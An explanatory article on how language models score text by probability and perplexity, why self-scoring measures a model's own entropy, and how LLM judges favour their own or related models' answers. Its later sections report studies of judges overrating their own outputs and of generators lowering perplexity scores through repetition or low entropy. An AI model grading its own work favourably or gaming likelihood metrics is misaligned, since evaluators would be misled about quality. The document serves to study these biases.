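# Scoring a language model's text with its own probabilities, or with independent models trained on one language

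## How a language model assigns a score to text

A language model is a computer system that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its predictions are probabilities, so it can write new text by picking likely pieces one after another, and it can also score existing text. The score takes little computation, and researchers often use it as a stand-in for quality. For example, if a model trained on many languages writes a paragraph in Swahili and no Swahili speaker is available, someone might propose grading the paragraph by the model's own probability for it. To judge whether a good grade would mean good Swahili, one has to know how the model calculates the score.

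### From tokens to a probability

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Most common English words are a single token, but words in other languages are often split into several. For example, in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

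Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. In the textbook's example, a model that has read "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44. Once "all" is in place, it gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The probability that the text continues with "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The chain rule of probability extends this to a text of any length:

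P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. The full definition in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2026) has one more factor, for a symbol that marks the end of the text. Without that symbol, the probabilities of all possible texts would not sum to one. The example below omits this factor for simplicity.

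The product of many small probabilities soon becomes too small to handle, so practitioners add their logarithms instead. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 bits, one with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. The following example uses invented probabilities for a sentence of four tokens.

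| Token | Probability given the tokens before it | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1/64 | 6 bits |
| fell | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| all | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| night | 1/2 | 1 bit |

The probability of the whole sentence is 1/16,384, and its surprisal is 14 bits, or 3.5 bits per token. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here 2 to the power 3.5, or about 11.3. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 11.3 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to the model.

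The score depends on both the text and the model. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy language of three words, red, green and blue, and the text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on this text. A model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the same text.

Entropy, by contrast, is a property of a probability distribution. It is the average surprisal of samples drawn from the distribution and scored with its own probabilities. The textbook's example is a race with eight horses. If all eight are equally likely to be picked, every pick has a surprisal of 3 bits, so the entropy is also 3 bits. If the favourite has probability 1/2, the next three have 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the last four have 1/64 each, the entropy drops to 2 bits. Low entropy means the picks vary little,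 whether or not the favourite is a good horse. Scoring picks from the second race with equal odds would give an average of 3 bits instead of 2. In general, scoring samples with a different distribution can't give an average surprisal below the entropy of the source.

### Why the average is per token, and what that costs

A total of 14 bits doesn't work as a grade, because every added token raises it. A 400-token essay at 2 bits per token totals 800 bits, even though its tokens were easier to predict than the short sentence's. Dividing the total by the number of tokens removes this penalty for length.

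Averaging over tokens also dilutes errors. One absurd word that adds 10 bits raises the average of a four-token sentence by 2.5 bits, but that of a 1,000-token text by only 0.01. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved a related result about copying strings of 0s and 1s. For a wide class of Transformers (the network design behind most current language models), if a model copies an ever-longer string correctly and confidently, there is another string that it copies wrongly, even though the log-perplexities of the two strings become arbitrarily close. The researchers also gave Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, strings of 0s and strings of 0s ending in a single 1. As the strings grew longer, the model's chance of copying the final 1 collapsed, and the gap in log-perplexity shrank, though noisily.

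Another problem is that tokenizers split text differently, which changes the per-token scores even when the probability of the text is the same. Suppose a second model gives "Rain fell all night" the same probability as the first, but its tokenizer splits the sentence into seven tokens. The total is still 14 bits, but the average is now 2 bits per token and the perplexity is 4, compared with 11.3 for the first model.

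Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, make the same point with untrained models. An untrained model spreads its probability about evenly over its vocabulary, so its average surprisal is the logarithm of the vocabulary size: 8 bits per token for a vocabulary of 256, and 16 bits for one of 65,536. The first model scores far better, although neither has learned anything. This is why textbooks say that perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well models predict text from many sources, asks its users either to adopt one shared vocabulary or to divide the total surprisal by the number of bytes in the text, which is the same for every tokenizer. Dividing by bytes is the better option when the vocabularies already differ, but it isn't neutral either. On English web text, Schaeffer and Koyejo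 found that it favours untrained models with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens over other untrained models. Scores for different languages are even harder to compare, because the texts themselves differ.

### Two uses of perplexity

Papers use the word perplexity for two procedures that answer different questions, and much of the confusion about self-scoring starts here.

Held-out perplexity measures how well a model predicts human-written text that researchers kept out of its training data. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with three simple models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on 1.5 million other words from the same newspaper. The first model used only the frequency of each word and had a perplexity of 962. The second also used the preceding word and had a perplexity of 170, and the third used the two preceding words and had a perplexity of 109.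 Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the models improved with more context. If a model has already seen the test text, its perplexity will be misleadingly low.

Even in this role perplexity is imperfect, because it depends on both a model's accuracy and its confidence. Suppose one model answers 90% of a series of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 0.99, while another answers 85% correctly and always gives its answer 0.85. The average surprisal of the correct answers is about 0.68 bits for the first model and 0.61 for the second, so the less accurate model has the better perplexity. Veličković and colleagues map out where such reversals happen, which is when extra confidence does not come with enough extra accuracy.

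The other procedure scores machine-written text, keeping the scoring model fixed while the text varies. If the scorer is an outside model, the result is called generative perplexity. *RangeSWA* (2026), a paper about generating longer texts, computes it with GPT-2 Large, a version of a 2019 OpenAI model, and treats lower values as better.

That convention comes from the held-out test, where people wrote the text, so failing to predict it counts against the model. The same reasoning doesn't apply to generated text, and a generator can get a low perplexity by writing something dull. *RangeSWA* warns that a low value may come from heavy repetition, and reports two measures of repetition and variety beside it. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) scored a handful of generated continuations with the open model OLMo2-13B. The lowest perplexities were for a continuation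 made of repetitions and one that was correct but very simple, and the highest was for a well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" to describe a sound. So few texts are weak evidence of how often this happens, but they do show that a better text can get a higher perplexity than a worse one.

*Look It Up* (2026), a paper on watermarking (hiding a detectable signal in generated text), had Meta's Llama 2 7B write about 7,000 passages of 200 tokens with a watermark and about 7,000 without. Google's Gemma 4 31B then scored them. Median perplexity was 4.22 without the watermark and 9.58 with it. The watermark was bound to raise perplexity because it pushes the generator away from its most probable tokens. The increase doesn't show whether readers would find the text any worse, and the paper uses other measures for that.

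Some researchers have the generator score text itself, as the Swahili proposal effectively does. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) calls the result "self-perplexity" and finds that human-written text generally scores higher, that is, worse, than the model's own. Used as a measure of quality, self-perplexity would therefore rank human writing below the output of a model trained on it. More likely, the scores differ because people don't write in the patterns the model rates as most probable, while a model scoring its own samples is, on average, measuring its own entropy.

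### Two kinds of judge

Here, the generator is the model that produces the text, and the judge is the model that scores it. They may be the same model.

A likelihood judge scores text with the probabilities it assigns to the tokens, as in all the examples so far. A prompted judge receives the text with an instruction, such as to rate its fluency from 1 to 5, and writes a grade. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) surveys both. Prompted judges are far more flexible because they can apply almost any criterion that someone can put into words, and they can also write reasons for a grade. But small changes in the instruction can change the grade, some judges favour longer answers, and many run on commercial models that their owners update often, which makes results hard to reproduce.

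Scoring text by a model's probabilities and prompting the same model for a judgment can give different results. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested this with pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They compared the probabilities that a model gave the two sentences, and they also prompted the model to choose the better English sentence. Across six models, comparing probabilities generally worked as well as prompting or better, and the results of the two methods differed more as the prompt became less like next-word prediction. All six models are old now, and current ones follow instructions much better, so the size of the gap has probably changed. But prompting still tests both what a model has learned and whether it can report it.

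Unlike prompted judges, likelihood judges require access to the model's probabilities. Two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted, OpenAI removed the option of getting the probability of an arbitrary token from one of its models. Likelihood judges are therefore usually open models that researchers can run themselves.

### What a probability can measure

At best, a probability score measures fluency and typicality, meaning whether the text reads like the text the judge was trained on. This can be useful. Ito and colleagues describe a metric for grammar-correction systems that uses GPT-2's perplexity and reportedly agrees with human ratings better than older metrics do, which compare the output with human corrections.

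Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, split the probability of a sentence into how likely anyone is to express its message and whether the sentence expresses that message grammatically. A grammatical sentence can therefore get a lower probability than an ungrammatical one if its message is less likely. GPT-2, for example, assigns a higher surprisal (a lower probability) to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon.

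Comparing sentences with nearly the same message helps isolate the effect of grammar on probability. In a minimal pair, two sentences differ in one grammatical feature and only one of them is correct. On such pairs, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama 3 70B gave the correct sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. In a second test, all the sentences were pooled, and the measure was the chance that a random correct sentence outscores a random incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It never rose above 0.75, even after corrections for sentence length and word frequency. Like a pooled sentence, the Swahili paragraph is scored without a near-identical version for comparison, so a middling score could mean faulty grammar or an unusual subject.

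Low perplexity does not show that a text is true or useful. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can have low perplexity on text that is factually wrong. A fluent paragraph may also be of little use because it doesn't answer the reader's question.

The probability of a text on its own also cannot show whether the text is faithful to a source. A Swahili translation that drops a "not" may be as fluent as a correct one, and a judge that sees only the Swahili cannot detect the error. Ito and colleagues treat correspondence with the source as a separate check, which evaluators often combine with perplexity. One such check, a metric called Prism-src, uses a translation model to compute how probable the output is given the original sentence. This requires a judge that can see the source and translate it.

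## What happens when a model scores its own text

When a model scores its own samples, the average score measures the model's own entropy. One line proves this, and a second shows what changes when a different model does the scoring.

### Two identities

Call the generator q, and write q(x) for the probability it gives to a text x. If q writes the texts, x turns up with probability q(x). If q also scores them, the surprisal of x is −log q(x). To get the expected score, weight the surprisal of each possible text by how often the text turns up, and add everything together:

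Σ q(x) × [−log q(x)] = H(q)

The left side is the definition of entropy. The formula depends only on q, not on human language or any other standard, so a model of excellent Swahili and a model of gibberish get the same expected self-score if their entropies are equal.

Now suppose an outside model r does the scoring. The texts still turn up with probability q(x), but the surprisal of each is −log r(x). This equals −log q(x) + log [q(x)/r(x)], so the expected score splits into two parts:

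Σ q(x) × [−log r(x)] = H(q) + Σ q(x) × log [q(x)/r(x)] = H(q) + KL(q || r)

The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra surprisal from scoring q's texts with r instead of q. It is zero when the two models give every text the same probability and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if q sometimes writes a text that has probability zero under r. The order of the models matters because KL(q || r) averages over the texts that q writes. It therefore penalises a generator heavily for writing things that are improbable under r, but much less for never writing many of the things that are probable under r.

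*Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), a critique of scoring generated text with a fixed outside model, compares this result with the held-out test. If p is the distribution of the human text in that test, a model r has an expected score of H(p) + KL(p || r). H(p) is unknown but the same for every model tested, so any difference between two models' scores is a difference in divergence from human text. When the text comes from a generator, the entropy term is the generator's own entropy, which can change. *SOL* (2026), a paper on measuring the distance between two collections of text, points out that a generator can therefore lower its score by lowering its entropy instead of moving closer to the judge, so outside judges can be exploited.

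When a model scores its own text, r and q are the same model, so the divergence is zero and only the entropy remains. The score therefore lacks the term that distinguished good models from bad ones in the held-out test.

### An example with four sentences

Suppose a judge r gives three good sentences probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8, and a bad sentence 1/64. The rest of its probability goes to other sentences. The surprisals of the four sentences under r are 1, 3, 3 and 6 bits. Three generators write as follows.

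| Generator | What it writes | Self-score | Judge's score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Each of the four sentences equally often | 2 bits | 3.25 bits | 1.25 bits |
| B | Always the bad sentence | 0 bits | 6 bits | 6 bits |
| C | Always the first good sentence | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Generator A gives each sentence a probability of 1/4, so its self-score is always 2 bits. B and C give whatever they write a probability of 1, so both have a self-score of 0 bits, the best possible. Self-scoring therefore ties B with C, and it ranks B above A even though three quarters of A's sentences are good. The judge's scores put C first, A second and B last.

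The last column is the judge's score minus the self-score. *Generative Frontiers* (2026), a paper on evaluating text generators, writes the divergence in this form. By this measure A and C are nearly equal, because the subtraction removes the penalty for A's variety. The self-score is therefore useful here as an estimate of the entropy to subtract from the judge's score.

The judge ranks the generators correctly only because its probabilities happen to follow quality. If r had assigned the bad sentence a probability of 1/2, B would have ranked first. A low score under r also doesn't mean that a generator's output resembles samples from r. Those samples would average at least 1.83 bits under r, however r's remaining probability is distributed, and C scores lower than that by repeating one sentence.

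### One long text instead of an average

Both identities are about averages over many texts. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) proved in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that the score of a single long text carries little more information than those averages.

At each position in a text, the model's probability distribution over the next token has an entropy. The theorem is that as a model's text gets longer, its average surprisal per token gets closer to the average of those entropies, with a probability that approaches one. A sampled token's surprisal may be higher or lower than the entropy at its position, but the differences cancel out over many positions. Because the tokens in a text depend on one another, the proof uses a version of the law of large numbers that doesn't require independent draws. The proof's one condition is that every non-zero token probability is at least some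 tiny fixed value, such as one in ten billion.

Mudireddy and colleagues also give a bound for texts of finite length. For example, suppose the surprisal at every position varies around its entropy with a standard deviation of 2 bits. Then, in a text of 1,000 tokens, the chance that the self-score is more than 0.32 bits from the average entropy is at most 4%.

Two long texts from the same model can still get different self-scores, because the average entropy varies from text to text. The model has fewer plausible next words when writing a list of the chemical elements than when writing a short story, so the list will have a lower perplexity regardless of which is better written.

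The paper also works through a toy case in which two models draw each token independently. A long text from the first model will typically have a lower perplexity under that model than under the second, which gives every generator a home advantage when it scores its own text. (Prompted judges that favour their own answers are a separate problem.)

All of this assumes that the generator samples from the same probabilities it scores with, and often it doesn't. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and other common settings make probable tokens even more probable. If the text comes from a distribution s, the second identity applies with s as the generator and q as the judge, so the expected score is H(s) + KL(s || q). The formula still has no term for human language. Under greedy decoding, the entropy is zero for a given prompt, and the score is the surprisal of a single text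 made up of the model's most probable token at each step.

### Repetition makes mistakes look probable

Generator B gets its perfect self-score by writing the same sentence every time. A model can get part of the same benefit by repeating itself within one text. Just, Ko and Jia (2025), in *The Signal Is in the Steps*, measured this effect while studying how to choose training data for a smaller "student" model, which learns from worked solutions to maths problems written by "teacher" models. When there are several correct solutions, an existing method picks the one with the highest average log-probability under the student. This isn't strictly self-scoring, because the teachers wrote the text, but the same effect occurs in any model that predicts each token from the text before it, including the model that wrote the text.

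The number 177 appears three times in one solution, first in the calculation, then in a check and finally in the answer. The model gave its last digit a probability of 16.0% the first time (2.6 bits of surprisal), 90.4% the second (0.15 bits) and 99.99% the third (almost 0 bits). The probability rose because the number was already in the context and the model only had to copy it, not because the calculation had become more certain.

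The researchers also tried a false sentence, "1+1 is 3, so the answer is 3". The first "3" had a probability of 4.9% and the second 97.7%. Their surprisals are about 4.4 bits and 0.03 bits, so the average is 2.2 bits, half that of the first "3" alone. Stating the error ten times would reduce the average much further.

To see how general this is, Just and colleagues took about 800 solutions from each of three teachers and scored every token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the problem and a short stretch before the token. The full context lowered surprisal by about 1.0 to 1.2 bits per token in the first tenth of a solution, and by 1.2 to 1.6 bits by the end. Some of this difference must be legitimate, since earlier text helps predict later text in ways other than copying, and most of the difference was there from the start. Still, the growth is what one would expect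 from copying, and it mattered for training. Qwen3-32B, which has a wordy, repetitive style, showed the largest difference. Its solutions had the highest average probability under both students tested, but training on them gave the worst results.

Filler adds to the problem. The paper proves that a wrong solution can outscore a correct one of equal length if its filler is slightly more predictable and the text is long enough. Suppose ten tokens carry the reasoning, and the wrong solution scores at most 5 bits worse on each of these but at least 0.1 bits better on every other token. It then wins whenever the texts are longer than 510 tokens, and the solutions in the study ran to more than 12,000.

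Average probability did predict which solutions were better for training when they all came from one teacher. The researchers split each teacher's solutions into thirds by their probability under the student, and trained the student separately on each third. With QwQ-32B as the teacher, average accuracy on the maths tests was 0.320 after training on the least probable third, 0.349 for the middle third and 0.382 for the most probable. The student scored 0.353 before this training, so the less probable solutions slightly lowered its accuracy. As with minimal pairs, the score is more informative when the texts are otherwise alike.

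The researchers also got better results by splitting each solution into steps, scoring each step with only a few earlier steps as context, and averaging over the steps. When they used this score to choose among solutions from all three teachers, the larger student reached an accuracy of 0.726, compared with 0.632 when they chose by full-text probability and 0.651 when they chose at random. All three runs used the same student, so the old method's problem was how it combined the probabilities. A step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake can still score well under the new method.

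A model that falls into a loop while writing tends to give its own text an excellent score. Scoring the text by its likelihood under a separate model doesn't solve this, because that model can also predict the repetition by copying from the context.

### What a ratio of self-scores can show

In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) used a model's own probabilities only to check their method for side effects. They wanted to improve Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on maths problems in languages other than English. Each prompt held six worked examples in English and then a question in, say, Swahili. They ran matching English and Swahili texts through the model, took the average difference between its internal activations for the two, and added that difference to the activations while the model read the prompt. Average accuracy over 12 languages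 rose from 61.0% to 65.9%.

Changing a model's activations can also damage its output. To check for this, the researchers generated answers with and without steering, using greedy decoding, and scored both sets with the unsteered model. Mean perplexity was 1.244 without steering and 1.256 with it.

A perplexity of 1.244 corresponds to an average probability of about 80% per token. It is this low mostly because the decoding method picks the most probable token every time, and it would be very surprising for human-written text. Kirtane and Huang make the same point and instead report the ratio of the two perplexities for each language, which averages 1.009 and ranges from 0.994 for Japanese to 1.031 for Basque and French.

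The ratio is a fair test of what they asked. If steering had pushed the model into output to which it normally assigns very low probability, the ratio should have been well above 1. A ratio slightly above 1 isn't evidence of harm, because the model that scored the unsteered answers had also picked their tokens, which gave those answers an advantage. Differences this small may partly be noise. In Japanese, no steering setting beat the baseline in validation, so the method uses the unsteered model. Identical outputs would give a ratio of exactly 1, but the reported value is 0.994.

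The ratio is very weak evidence of quality. Accuracy rose by almost five points while perplexity got marginally worse, so anyone grading by self-perplexity would have rejected the improvement. Without steering, Bengali had the lowest perplexity of the 12 languages, 1.123, but an accuracy of 57%, while Spanish had a perplexity of 1.231 and an accuracy of 77%. A steered model that produced predictable but clumsy sentences could also pass the check easily. The study provides even weaker evidence about the quality of the Swahili, because the reasoning in the prompt's worked examples is in English, and the reasoning in many of the answers probably was too.

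### Own probabilities as a sign of a correct answer

So far the evidence is against self-scoring, but some researchers have got useful results from a model's own probabilities. The most ambitious claim comes from *Language Models can Evaluate Themselves via Probability Discrepancy* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024). In their method, ProbDiff, a model answers a question and then revises its answer several times. ProbDiff compares the model's average log-probability for the last version with that for the first. It treats a large drop as a sign of a weak model, on the assumption that a capable model has many good answers of similar probability, while a weak model's probabilities fall steeply away from its first answer. The researchers report results on par with evaluation by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on translation, summarisation, blog writing and several general benchmarks.

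A difference is better than the raw score because it cancels out some of a model's general predictability, but it doesn't get rid of generator B. The revision prompt allows the model to leave an answer unchanged if it is already good enough, and an unchanged answer has a discrepancy of zero. A model that repeats a bad answer would therefore score very well. The measure was also checked against another model's judgments, and the models are from 2023 and early 2024.

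The evidence is firmer for a narrower claim, that a model's own probabilities help to predict whether a short factual answer is correct. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compares several ways of making this prediction. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, answered 10,705 test questions. All but 164 came from SQuAD, a data set that gives the model a passage containing the answer. An automatic grader compared the model's answers with reference answers and marked 81% as correct. For each confidence score, the researchers calculated the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one, the same measure used in the pooled grammar test in the previous section. They also calculated the largest share of answers that a user could accept without review while keeping the accepted ones 95% accurate. They repeated both tests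 on six other sets of questions.

| Confidence score | Separation, original questions | Separation, new question sets | Accepted at 95% accuracy, original | Accepted at 95% accuracy, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.88 | 0.82 | 62.1% | 20.7% |
| Classifiers trained on the text alone | 0.80 | 0.73 | 9.0–22.7% | 0.3–0.4% |
| The model's own probability for the answer | 0.80 | 0.73 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
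| The same model, prompted to judge the answer | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| A confidence figure the model writes with its answer | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model's own probability does well here for a method that needs no training, and clearly better than asking the model for an assessment. Both researchers work for Egen AI, the consultancy that funded the study, and they propose the method in the top row. They had no obvious reason to inflate the result in the third row.

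That 0.80 depends on averaging over only the tokens of the short answer. The model's full output also contained formatting and a longer explanation, which made up four fifths of the tokens. When the average included all the tokens, the separation fell to 0.64. Grading a whole paragraph by its probability is closer to averaging over the full output.

Confidence scores can be well calibrated and still barely help to tell right answers from wrong ones. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so a score is well calibrated if, for example, about 60% of the answers with a confidence of 0.6 are correct. The confidence figures the model wrote had a low calibration error of 0.07 because they clustered around its overall accuracy of 81%. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.81 would produce no calibration error, but it wouldn't identify any of the wrong answers.

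### P(True) in six languages

Another confidence score, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "True" as opposed to "False" when it is shown its own answer and asked whether that answer is correct. Like a prompted judge, this method uses a prompt, but it takes the score from the model's probabilities rather than from the text it writes. The self-scores above instead measure how probable the answer itself was.

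In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of self-evaluation on ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi, and three sets of 960 questions: general trivia, multiple-choice exam questions, and questions about the history, geography and culture of places where the six languages are spoken. They independently varied the language of the question, the language requested for the answer, and the language of the final "is this correct?" instruction. This produced about a million answers and six million confidence scores.

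On average, P(True) separated correct from incorrect answers fairly well on trivia (0.82) and the cultural questions (0.80), but less well on the exam questions (0.69). Calibration was poor on all three, with errors between 0.27 and 0.37. Qwen3-8B answered half of the cultural questions correctly, yet its median P(True) with English instructions was 1.000.

The scores also changed with the prompt, even when the answers stayed the same. Changing only the language of the final instruction shifted the average calibration error by up to 0.04. In one extreme case, a correct French answer got a P(True) of 1.00 when the instruction was in English or French, and below 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi. The researchers also switched Qwen3-8B's prompt format to the one meant for step-by-step reasoning, without letting it reason. For the same answers to the cultural questions, this improved its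 calibration error from 0.24 to 0.14 but lowered its separation from 0.86 to 0.57, which is close to guessing.

Yeom and colleagues had planned to use a multilingual prompted judge to decide which answers were correct, and checked it by rating a sample of answers themselves. On the exam questions, the judge marked 66.0% of the sample as correct, while the human reviewers accepted 37.9%, so the researchers switched to matching the chosen option against the answer key. Accuracy on English questions was 0.198 higher than on Hindi ones by the answer key, but only 0.038 higher by the judge's labels, which would have hidden most of the gap. The larger figure is probably too high, because some of the translated questions had corrupted options.

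### Why confidence still can't be the grade

Both of these studies use reference answers for grading and test the confidence score against them. A result such as 0.80 describes how well the score agrees with a standard the model had no part in setting. Using confidence as the grade removes that standard. Two models with an average confidence of 0.95 would get the same grade even if one is right 95% of the time and the other half the time.

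Good separation within one model does not justify comparing confidence between models. Suppose two models give the same answers, half of them correct. The first assigns a confidence of 0.6 to each correct answer and 0.1 to each wrong one, while the second assigns 0.99 and 0.95. Both separate right from wrong perfectly, but their average confidence is 0.35 and 0.97. Alves and Vermeersch note that any rescaling that keeps the answers in the same order of confidence leaves the separation unchanged. A developer could therefore raise a model's average confidence as much as they liked without improving its answers.

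A threshold that works has to be checked again on new material. In the table above, a user relying on the model's own probability could accept 15.4% of the original answers at 95% accuracy but only 0.3% of the answers to the new question sets, although the separation fell only from 0.80 to 0.73. The accepted share fell partly because the model got fewer of the new questions right, which a user without labels would not have known.

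The Swahili paragraph from the previous section has no correct answer to compare it with, and a model's high probability for the right capital city is not evidence that it gives higher probabilities to better Swahili prose. To test this, Swahili speakers could grade a few hundred of the model's paragraphs, and researchers could check whether the model's own probabilities separate the good ones from the bad. If they did, the probabilities might help to sort more paragraphs from the same model on similar subjects. Researchers would need new grades for a new model or a new kind of text.

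## Language models that favour their own and related models' answers

The entropy result in the previous section applies only to likelihood judges, and no theorem relates a prompted judge's grade to how predictable the text is. But prompted judges often overrate their own answers relative to an independent standard, which is called self-preference. Some also favour answers from models by the same developer. Anyone choosing an outside judge therefore has to decide how different it needs to be from the generator.

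### Early studies, 2023 to 2025

The models in these studies are obsolete, so the numbers are mostly of historical interest, but later work builds on the methods and explanations.

In *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023) studied likelihood judges such as BARTScore, T5Score and GPTScore, which researchers were increasingly using to grade summaries. Each judge adds up the log-probabilities that a language model gives to the summary's tokens, given either the source article or a human-written reference summary. The team had many versions of six kinds of model summarise 500 documents from each of two news collections, then scored the summaries with 20 judges built on the same kinds of model.

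They rescaled each judge's scores so that its favourite generator got 1 and its least favourite 0. The high scores clustered where the judge and the generator were the same model or close relatives. This pattern was stronger when the judge saw the source article instead of a reference summary. The study gives no single figure for the bias. On a small sample with human ratings, no judge agreed strongly with people. The highest correlation was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement.

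Besides shared weights, summary length and training data also affected the scores. Most BARTScore and GPTScore judges scored longer summaries higher, and some BART models wrote very long ones, which may account for part of their advantage. Judges also gave higher scores to generators trained on the same examples as they were. For example, T5 judges with extra training on XSUM, a collection of one-sentence summaries, scored BART models with that training above T5 models without it.

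Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether prompted judges that favour their own text can also identify it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised 2,000 news articles. Each model was then given pairs of summaries, one its own and the other by a different model or a person. In separate prompts, it was asked to choose the better summary and the one it had written. The researchers measured its confidence from the probabilities of the two options, averaged over both orders of presentation. When the summaries swapped places, Llama 2 reversed its preference in 89% of cases and GPT-4 in 25%.

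GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After extra training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both exceeded 90%. A model's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, followed the same trend. This supports the idea that recognition causes the preference, though some third property could affect both.

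The study measured self-preference as a model's average confidence that its own summary was the better one. A high score could mean that the model's summaries really were better, and the study had no human standard of quality to check this against. But the scores of two competing models added up to more than 1, so at least one of them overrated its own summaries. For example, if GPT-4's average confidence in its own summaries over GPT-3.5's were 0.7, and GPT-3.5 rated the summaries the same way, GPT-3.5's confidence in its own would be 0.3, for a total of 1.

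*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) measures how much language models favour their own answers by comparing their judgements with human votes. The votes come from Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared answers from two models. A judge's bias score is the rate at which it agrees with people who preferred its own answer, minus the rate at which it agrees with people who preferred the other answer. GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the 1,960 votes for its own answers but only 42.5% of the 278 votes against them. Its score of 0.520 was the largest among eight judges. Three of the eight had negative scores, meaning they tended to underrate their own answers.

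The figure for GPT-4 could be much too high. People preferred its answer in 88% of these pairs, and many of the few votes against it may be mistakes or matters of taste. If one vote in ten were a random mistake, a judge that always picked the better answer would agree with nearly all the votes for GPT-4 but only about 22% of the votes against it. It would score 0.78 on this measure without any bias.

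### The perplexity explanation

The judges in the Chatbot Arena study were not told which model had written each answer. Wataoka and colleagues suggested that the judges were responding to each answer's perplexity. A model's own text usually has low perplexity under that model, so a judge that favours predictable text will tend to favour its own. If this is right, a prompted grade has some of the same problems as a likelihood score.

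To test the idea, they calculated the judge's perplexity on both answers in each pair and grouped the pairs by the difference. They then compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the first answer. Lower perplexity influenced four of the six judges more than it influenced people. For most judges, the pattern was about the same whether or not one of the answers was the judge's own.

The researchers could not get perplexities from GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, so they could not test the explanation on it. The explanation also fits one of the four judges, OASST-Pythia 12B, badly. This early open chat model responded to perplexity more strongly than people did but tended to underrate its own answers.

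Pombal, Rei and Martins tested the explanation on newer models in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Their judges graded with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria. Twelve models from five families both wrote and judged answers on three benchmarks. IFEval has instructions that a program can check, such as to use no commas. LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and each criterion is whether the code passes a particular test. HealthBench has medical conversations with more subjective criteria, so the researchers used the majority vote of five large models as the standard.

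The measure covers only criteria that an answer fails. A judge's overestimation rate for a generator is the share of that generator's failures that the judge marks as passes. The self-preference ratio is the judge's rate for its own answers divided by its average rate for models from other families. A judge that is equally lenient with all models gets a ratio of 1, which means no self-preference. A ratio of 2 means that the judge is twice as likely to miss a failure in its own answers as in answers from other families.

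They could calculate perplexity for the nine judges with open weights. For each judge, they sorted all twelve generators' answers by their perplexity under that judge and split them into four equal groups. Each group contained answers of roughly similar perplexity, some by the judge and some by other models. If perplexity were the whole explanation, the ratio within each group should have been about 1.

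In the group with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61), 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. The LiveCodeBench result is evidence against perplexity as a full explanation. The HealthBench result is weak evidence either way, because the nine judges' ratios there average about 0.99 without grouping, which leaves almost no overall self-preference to explain. The IFEval result is compatible with the perplexity explanation. The group contains a quarter of all answers, which is wide enough that a judge's own answers may still have been more predictable than the others in it.

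A judge's own answers rarely have high perplexity under that judge, so the other three groups contain few of them and the ratio there is mostly noise. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 17.63 in the third group, with an interval from 0 to 44, and 0 in the fourth.

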